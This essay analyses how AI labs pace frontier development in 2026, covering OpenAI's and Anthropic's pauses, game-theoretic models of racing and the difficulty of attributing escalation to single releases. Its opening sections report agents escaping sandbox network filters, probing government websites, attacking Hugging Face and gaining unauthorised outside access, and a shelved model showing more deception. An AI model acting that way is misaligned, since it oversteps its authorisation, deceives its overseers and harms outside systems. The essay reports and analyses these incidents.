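OpenAI's second pause followed a new accident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be searching for information found a gap in its sandbox's network filters and reached a public chatbot outside. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. On 25 September the company announced that it had stopped training its latest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the company's other public services continued as normal.

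Condon (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing its agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI set no date for resuming training, promising to do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to pause again in future.

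OpenAI's decision not to restart the training run in which the agent had escaped is the most convincing detail. It planned a new run with more alignment work, although the old one already penalised such escapes. By abandoning the old run, OpenAI lost the computing power it had already put into it, even if the pause itself was short.

Three days later, Reuters summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Shelving a finished model delays its release, but it slows the development of capabilities only if the company also stops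 using the model for research or changes what it trains next.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. No accident had prompted the delay. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic had moved pretraining from November to January and might delay it further if its safety work had not progressed enough. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

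Anthropic did not present the delay as a reply to OpenAI. However, Amodei (2026) conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field", although a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practices.

Amodei's case for staying ahead is that competitors copy restraint as well as capability. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies, he says, then became more interested in the same practices. If this works, the industry has two reaction coefficients, one for capability and one for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that both effects exist but thinks the trade-off is a bad one. He considers Anthropic's own safety practices far from adequate, and points out that by Amodei's own account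 a company can influence others from second place.

### When slowing down pays

Two firms that care only about profit may still gain by slowing down, as Fudenberg and Koh's model shows. Let s be the speed at which the safety threshold rises, which is lower than a firm's full speed of 1. A firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

so its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance equally. Above the threshold, the risk of the shared disaster is λ per unit of time. (If the risk grows with the distance above the threshold, λ stands for a constant risk that would make racing equally valuable.)

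Suppose both firms start at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, but they bear the risk. If both move along the threshold at speed s, they bear no risk, but their profits grow at only s(α − β). Slowing down together therefore reduces each firm's profit growth by (1 − s)(α − β), and is worthwhile if λ is greater than this reduction.

A leader loses more growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. Alone, it gives up (1 − s)α in growth, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profits as fast as before. These two losses are the boundaries between the model's three ranges of risk. With α = 2, β = 1 and s = 0.5, the loss is 0.5 if both slow down and 1 if only the leader does.

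Below 0.5, the danger is too small to justify even a joint slowdown, and only racing can last. Above 1, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't, so only pacing can last. Between 0.5 and 1, either pattern can last.

In the middle range, two firms can keep racing even though both would be better off pacing. At a risk of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, a firm's future profits are worth 0.4 times its initial profit rate if both pace and 0.345 times if both race, so each would be about 16 percent better off if both paced. But in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up and 0.345 if it never slows, so it keeps racing.

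*Pacing the Frontier* described a similar problem. In the model, it also matters who is ahead, because the risk depends on the more capable firm. When two firms are level, one can't reduce the risk by stopping while the other carries on. If Anthropic leads, its delay might reduce the risk directly. If it is level with OpenAI, its delay helps mainly by encouraging OpenAI to slow down too.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms lose less growth when they move at the speed of the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh take that speed as given, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI were moving staff to raise it. Patience also makes pacing easier to sustain, or at least no harder.

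The results are less encouraging for firms already well above the threshold. Their existing models remain dangerous during a pause, and the further safety research has to catch up, the longer they must wait without growing. If two evenly matched firms following the pacing strategy are too far above the threshold, they stop waiting and race. Amodei's warning that progress had suddenly accelerated is therefore a reason to start early, since firms that wait until the gap is obvious may no longer find a pause worthwhile.

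OpenAI's pauses don't fit the pacing strategy neatly, because in the model a firm that is behind always races, and OpenAI was behind Anthropic at least in sales. 刘 reports second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion for OpenAI and more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and says some investors were disappointed. OpenAI's own accidents explain its pauses better than its position in the race does.

### The trouble with secret progress

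Firms can sustain pacing in the middle range by threatening to race if anyone cheats. The threat works only if they detect the cheating in time. In the version of the model with secrecy, a new capability stays hidden for a time L, until the firm deploys it.

A firm that cheats has a lead of (1 − s)L by the time its rival notices. The rival then races too, but neither firm can go faster than full speed, so the firm that cheated keeps its lead permanently.

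With the numbers above and a constant risk of 0.9, cheating is worth

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L)

while honest pacing is worth 0.4. If rivals can see everything at once, L is zero and cheating is worth only 0.345. Its value rises with the lag and passes 0.4 when L is about 0.61. Beyond that point, each firm would do better to cheat and the agreement collapses.

The longest lag at which pacing can last depends heavily on the level of risk. If the risk is 0.6 instead of 0.9, that limit falls to about 0.09. In one unit of time, a racing firm whose rival stood still would multiply its profits by about seven. If that took a year, the limit would be roughly seven months at a risk of 0.9 and one month at 0.6. Below 0.5, no amount of openness makes pacing last, and above 1, pacing can last with any lag, so openness matters most when the danger is moderate.

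In this version of the model, only deployed AI creates risk. The accidents of 2026 make that look wrong, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. If a secret AI system can cause a disaster before it earns anything, cheating is less attractive than calculated, but a rival's secret project is also a danger outsiders can't see.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by giving outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, access to unreleased models. This was Amodei's first step, and he reported in November that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can ask these organisations to delay publication, and such a delay is part of L for a competitor waiting to learn whether OpenAI has kept its word.

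### Charges of self-interest

Some people suspected OpenAI of presenting a forced slowdown as a safety measure. 刘 reports online comments that the August pause might be marketing, or an example for other companies that wanted to excuse a disappointing training run. Outsiders could not tell a safety pause from a failed run. In September OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui notes that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Such a shortage might force a company to slow its training whatever it thought about safety.

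The accidents were real, though, and some of the evidence came from outside OpenAI. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to break into a Department of Education website. A shortage of chips might have made a pause more convenient, but it wouldn't explain why OpenAI abandoned a run it had already paid for.

Anthropic's delay attracted suspicion for a different reason. The company had just gone public, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose by about 7 percent when trading opened after the announcement. The shares should have fallen if investors had expected the delay to lose many customers. But other news could also have affected the price. The essay announcing the delay also proposed new laws, and rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic could use AI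 to defeat encryption. Anthropic later published the research behind the rumours and explained that it had no practical consequences.

If Anthropic really gave up little by delaying, the delay gives rivals little reason to believe in its restraint. Anthropic may still have been sincere, since a company can profit from a decision it would have made anyway.

A related charge is that the leading firms want rules that would shut out newcomers. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect established companies. Amodei proposes that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic says it will try waiting 14 days on its own. A cynic would say that Anthropic wants to impose on others a wait it won't accept itself. A more generous explanation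 is that, as in the model, a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rivals. Both explanations predict that a voluntary wait would be shorter than a compulsory one.

Other critics thought Anthropic was doing too little. More than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco offices on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had said that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Such pressure would push the company towards a delay even if its rivals' behaviour did not change, so it belongs in the grievance term of Richardson's equations, with a negative sign.

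### Telling a slower pace from a later date

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training within a few months of each other, soon after both had accidents. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, and in early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the newest models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online. The timing is consistent with a reaction model in which one company's restraint led to the other's, but the accidents could also have been a common cause of both slowdowns, in the way that cheaper computing can lead both companies to grow.

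By early December OpenAI had agreed to outside assessments and released a successor to the model it shelved. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* covers the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after GPT-6.1 had been due. OpenAI took both steps before Anthropic announced its delay, so neither can be a response to it. Anthropic's request that other companies follow its example was only a few days old in early December, and a rival could have changed its training plans that week without telling anyone.

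Governments had not removed the reasons to race either. Condon quotes President Trump as saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. An American company that slows down therefore has to consider Chinese developers as well as its competitors in San Francisco. Brown's remark may be truer of one group than the other.

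Public statements of support for pacing, such as Altman's and Musk's, require almost no sacrifice and include no schedule to check them against. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because it has an original date and a new one, although both dates come from the company. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic could in principle confirm that pretraining had been due to start in November.

Even a genuine delay may slow progress by less than its length. If training costs fall fourfold each year, as Amodei assumed in his essay on DeepSeek, waiting six weeks makes the same result about 15 percent cheaper. A run that would have taken four months could then finish about 18 days faster on the same budget, recovering more than two fifths of the delay. Anthropic could lose even less time if it used the wait to prepare a larger run, but it could lose more if the researchers it moved to safety would otherwise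 have found the improvements that reduce training costs.

A change of pace would show up in how much computing power a company spends on training and research over several months, and in when its internal models reach given levels of ability. OpenAI's abandoned run is the closest to direct evidence so far, but nobody outside the company knows how large it was or how quickly another run replaced it.

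## Attributing an escalation to a single release

A company is usually said to "advance the frontier" when its new model is better than everyone else's. A developer that wants to avoid advancing the frontier because it fears speeding up the whole field has reason to prefer a definition based on effects, under which a release advances the frontier if it makes competitors go faster than they otherwise would have.

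The two definitions can give different answers. DeepSeek's R1 was slightly weaker than a model OpenAI had already released, so it did not advance the frontier in the first sense, but it did in the second sense if it made anyone hurry. A record-breaking model that nobody outside the company hears about advances the frontier only in the first sense.

The first definition is easier to apply. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, though he saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One gap is that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Still, a company can calculate its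 loss without knowing anything about its competitors. To apply the effect-based definition, it would need to know what its rivals had planned, when they learned of the release, what they did next, and what they would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic said in its 2023 statement that it generally did not publish research on capabilities because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This policy applied to publications. The statement said only that Anthropic aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating new abilities. In *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, an online discussion of the statement, one commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front, but not at the very front, to avoid accelerating a race.

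In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, saying that it "sets new industry benchmarks", and critics accused the company of breaking a promise. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, Dario Amodei had given Dustin Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic, the impression that the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", though this was "not a hard public commitment". In the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post, an Anthropic employee denied that any commitment had been made and said that people had misunderstood general remarks about strategy. A critic replied that another employee remembered the idea as widespread in 2022.

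One difficulty is that "meaningfully advance the frontier" can refer to the model or to its effect on rivals. Anthropic advertised Claude 3 as the best model available, but that doesn't show whether it sped anyone up. Another LessWrong post, *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, tried to answer that question.

The post discusses what OpenAI would cut to release its next model three months early. OpenAI could hardly skimp on training, because it would want to beat Claude 3, but it might cut safety testing or product development. The post considers it unlikely that OpenAI would hurry. Google had also published results for Gemini Ultra before Claude 3 came out, so only a reaction to what Claude 3 added to those results could be attributed to Claude 3. OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks after Claude 3, but that would be evidence of a reaction only if OpenAI had planned a later date, and it has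 not said what it planned.

### One jump in Richardson's equations

In Richardson's model the counterfactual is easy to find, because one can run the equations with and without the move in question. In the stable example, where k = l = 0.5, a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, both sides sit at 20. Suppose Y's level jumps once to 24, and the equations then run as before. After t years, X's level exceeds 20 by

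2(e^(−0.5t) − e^(−1.5t))

This excess peaks at about 0.77 after thirteen months and then shrinks toward zero. X did react to the jump, but after ten years the two levels are almost exactly where they would have been without it.

Now let k and l be 1.2, which makes the race unstable. With both sides at 20, each is already growing by 14 a year before Y jumps. If Y then jumps by 4, X's excess is 2(e^(0.2t) − e^(−2.2t)), which grows without limit.

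| Years after the jump | X's excess, stable race | X's level without the jump, unstable race | X's excess, unstable race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 35.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 140 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 467 | 14.8 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 3,772 | 109 |

Without Y's jump, X's level follows −50 + 70e^(0.2t), and with it the level soon settles onto −50 + 72e^(0.2t). The second curve is the first shifted earlier by ln(72/70)/0.2, or about 0.14 years, so from then on X reaches each level about seven weeks sooner than it would have without the jump. After twenty years X has 109 extra units as a result, over five times its original arsenal, but someone who blames the jump for all of them would miss that it only brought forward growth that would have happened anyway.

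### Causing a race and hastening it

Y's jump hastened X's buildup. A move causes a race in the stronger sense only if the race would not have happened without it, and the model allows this too. With k and l still at 1.2 but both grievance terms changed to −4, each country would prefer fewer arms if it had no rival. Both sides can now stay at 20 forever if nothing disturbs them. If Y jumps by 4, X's excess follows the same formula as before, but there would have been no race without the jump.

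We therefore can't tell from X's excess alone whether Y caused the race or hastened it. We also need to know where X was heading. Even in the case of pure causation, the two rivals won't stay balanced for long, because any small increase starts a race and any small cut sends both levels down. If Y had not jumped, something else would probably have tipped them, though perhaps towards disarmament.

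Hastening still matters to a developer that wants more time for safety research. If ten companies each made a jump like Y's at the same moment, and X reacted to all of them, the combined jump of 40 would hasten X by about fifteen months, although each company's own contribution would be a matter of weeks. Earlier jumps also have a larger effect. The same jump of 4 made five years later, when both levels are much higher, hastens X by only about 19 days.

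It also matters whether a company hastens its launches or its research. A commenter on *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* imagined that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 by February 2023 and was holding it back until 14 March for fun. Pressure from a rival might then have brought the launch forward by a month, but OpenAI's researchers would have been working on the next model either way, so their research might not have sped up at all.

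### Moves that last

Some releases are better described as a lasting increase than as a jump that fades. In the stable example, if Y rises to 24 and stays there, X settles permanently at 22.

A release can also change the coefficients. If a launch convinces the managers of both companies to watch each other more closely, and k and l rise from 0.5 to 0.6, both sides settle at 25 instead of 20. They would also settle at 25 if the launch showed that customers will pay for AI, so that growth became easier to afford and a and b fell from 1 to 0.9. The same would happen if excited investors raised both grievance terms from 10 to 12.5. Within two years, any of these changes adds more to X's total effort than the single jump ever does.

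ChatGPT is the most plausible example of a lasting change. Its model was soon out of date, but companies and investors had learned how many people wanted a chatbot. The quality of a model is therefore a poor predictor of how much its release will accelerate the field.

A lead in capability seems to fade. Zhang and colleagues found 47 occasions on which a developer's own release sharply improved its position relative to the five leading developers. On average, the lead fell from 0.51 standard deviations of capability to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year, because the other developers improved. These data can't show whether they sped up because of the release or continued at their usual pace.

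### Why the counterfactual is so hard to find

Cheaper computing, published research and AI systems that help with AI research speed up all developers at once. If three releases occur during this acceleration, a careless analyst can credit each with all of it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* warns of the same double counting in estimates of the risk of war, where one factor appears in several causal chains. Other news can also hide the reaction to a release. Taboga points out that the Chinese model Kimi K3 may have lowered share prices by more than they fell after its release, because other news that week may have pushed prices up.

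Sometimes two causes are each sufficient. Suppose X reacts only to its strongest rival, and Y and Z both jump from 20 to 24 on the same day. Without either one of those jumps, X would still face a rival at 24. If we judge a cause by what would have happened without it, neither jump made X react, although together they plainly did. This problem wouldn't arise if X reacted to the sum of its rivals' levels, because the two effects would add up. Google was in roughly this position in early 2023. ChatGPT had alarmed it, but Microsoft's new Bing would probably have done so within months.

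A lab can also react to a rival's release before it happens. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and Claude in March 2023. If OpenAI hurried ChatGPT because of a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot, a study that used only public release dates would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had reacted to OpenAI.

The opposite error is to treat a release that was already planned as a reaction. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but OpenAI had already trained it. Epoch AI uses the phrase "four-minute mile effect" for laboratories that copy a breakthrough once they know it is possible, but the original case is ambiguous. Roger Bannister ran the first mile under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later, but Landy had been within about two seconds of the barrier since 1952.

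Finally, which company counts as the first mover depends on where the account starts. Google's "code red" was a response to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT may have been a response to Claude. Anthropic built Claude after its founders left OpenAI, where, according to the 2023 statement, the team had led the effort to train GPT-3. The first mover is OpenAI if the account starts with ChatGPT, Anthropic if it starts with Claude, and OpenAI again if it starts with GPT-3. The account could also start earlier, with the Google researchers who published the design that GPT-3 used.

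### A test on AI releases

A usable test would start with the rival's schedule before the release. For example, Altman promised on 17 January 2025, before R1 came out, to ship o3-mini in a couple of weeks, so R1 did not prompt that launch. Private schedules would be better evidence than public ones, since companies often announce a date only when they are nearly ready.

The second kind of evidence is a sudden change in how a company uses its computing power. A company that moves chips from one project to a training run has sacrificed other work to react, so the change is more convincing than a memo expressing worry. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate computing power, how much of their research AI carries out and how well they oversee their agents. Anthropic published a snapshot of its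 own figures, which can't show a reaction by itself, though monthly figures from several companies might.

Internal documents could show why the change happened. They need careful reading, because a manager who already wanted more chips will cite a competitor in the request, just as the American armed services cited the Soviet Union in theirs. A document is most useful if its author wrote it before the outcome was known and had no budget to defend.

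The researcher would then compare releases that seem to have caused a reaction with similar ones that did not. DeepSeek offers an unusually good pair. Its V3 model drew little public notice when it was published in December 2024, while R1 drew a great deal in January 2025. A rival that changed its plans in the first week of January was probably reacting to DeepSeek's engineering. One that changed them only after 27 January was more likely reacting to the publicity or to its own investors.

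Forecasts could substitute for the missing counterfactual. OpenAI consulted forecasters before it launched GPT-4. A company could go further by asking informed outsiders to predict its rivals' next release dates just before it announces a model and again a week later. The change in their predictions would show how much they thought the announcement had changed the rivals' schedules, though they might be wrong.

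Even with good records, small effects would be almost impossible to detect. Suppose launches miss a company's own schedule with a standard deviation of four weeks. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a seven-week effect, a researcher would need six or seven launches that followed a rival's release and as many that did not. Detecting a one-week effect would require about 250 of each. Zhang and colleagues count 30 frontier versions from all companies in the 116 weeks of their main sample.

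### What researchers have measured so far

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses a design that a study of rivals could borrow. It compares share prices in the days around 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek with those around 36 releases by less prominent companies. Around major releases, shares that usually move with AI news outperformed shares that don't. This shows that investors were paying attention, but it doesn't show that any laboratory changed its plans.

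The study also shows how much the choice of dates matters. It dates R1's release to 20 January. Its two shorter windows end one day after a release, so they miss the fall in Nvidia's shares a week after R1 came out.

Zhang and colleagues had trouble separating the effects of overlapping events in their weekly data on what developers buy. In the twelve weeks after a comparable rival model came out, an existing model's share of use fell by about 57 percent on average. But its share had already been falling by about 5 percent a week, which would have cut it by roughly 45 percent over twelve weeks without any new release. Periods without a release would help isolate the effect, but they found only three in which no leading model faced a comparable newcomer within two weeks. The effect of one release on a competitor's research will be even harder to isolate than its effect on sales.

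One finding does hint at a reaction. Anthropic was the marketplace's leading developer by revenue in 106 of the 116 weeks and released eight of the 30 frontier versions. Its median release came a week after a rival's. If the other 22 releases had been scattered at random over the period, a typical gap would have been three or four weeks. At most, this suggests that Anthropic chose its launch dates in response to competitors. But eight launches are few enough for the pattern to be luck, and companies may also prefer to launch in the same seasons.

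The companies have better evidence, and they have a reason to keep it private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This may well be true, but a company might also say it to protect its trade secrets. Either way, outsiders can't test whether developers accelerate each other, and part of the reason is that the developers believe they do. An evaluator with access to several companies could compare their schedules in confidence and publish only the result.

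### The case for blaming one company

Uncertainty about the size of an effect does not excuse a company that expected the effect. Satya Nadella said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance, and OpenAI considered whether GPT-4 would accelerate the race before launching it. It is also a weak defence that another company would have provoked the same reaction. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, American courts have often held the people who started both fires liable. Otherwise each could escape blame by pointing at the other, and companies that had all helped to create a race could do the same.

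*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a more general argument, mainly about states that want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. Supporters of racing tend to see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

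Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the rival's choice is not fixed, because racing makes the rival more likely to race too. Suppose the rival would race with probability p if its opponent holds back and q if its opponent races. Holding back is then worth 3 − 3p on average, and racing is worth 4 − 2q. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.9, holding back is worth 2.7 and racing only 2.2. With these payoffs, however, racing is the better choice whenever p is above one third, even if it makes the rival certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the numbers only to rank the outcomes, and they think racing is much more dangerous than its supporters admit, even for the winner.

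How much blame a first mover deserves depends on the same two probabilities. If it races and the rival follows, the chance that the rival would otherwise have held back is (q − p)/q, assuming that racing never deters a rival. With q at 0.9, that chance is 89 percent if p is 0.1 and 11 percent if p is 0.8. The argument is therefore strongest where a race has not yet begun. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which the same two philosophers wrote with Matthew Rendall, argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke the race it was meant to win. Among the leading American companies, p is probably much closer to 1, so it makes little sense to blame any one of them for the fact that the others are competing.

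Some people doubt that a strong new competitor speeds up the others at all. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that investors will pay more for a company with a monopoly on the best AI than for several companies with similar products. If OpenAI alone could have raised X billion dollars, the post suggests, OpenAI and Anthropic might raise a third of X each. In Richardson's terms, Claude 3 would have increased OpenAI's fatigue coefficient by making money harder to get. This could happen, but investment in AI has grown enormously while the number of serious competitors has increased. Some of that growth would have occurred anyway, but it is hard to see any sign of investors losing interest.

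Zhang and colleagues' estimates suggest that a release could make rivals either try harder or slow down. In their model of a market with three evenly matched developers, each has 27 percent of sales. One that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead in capability gets 46 percent, and one that falls equally far behind gets 14 percent. A developer gains more sales by pulling ahead than it loses by falling behind, so one whose rivals keep pace does best either to leap ahead or to drop back. A developer that is 0.3 standard deviations behind invests almost nothing in their calculations. A release that opened such a gap could therefore slow a rival down, while a smaller advance that left the developers nearly level could make them all try harder.

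Competitors can also copy safety practices, as Amodei argues. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* takes the view that Anthropic's position near the frontier led OpenAI to put more into alignment research than it otherwise would have.

The rival's own decisions also matter. OpenAI could have expected ChatGPT to make Google hurry, but Google's managers chose to shorten its safety reviews when they could have assigned more people to them instead.
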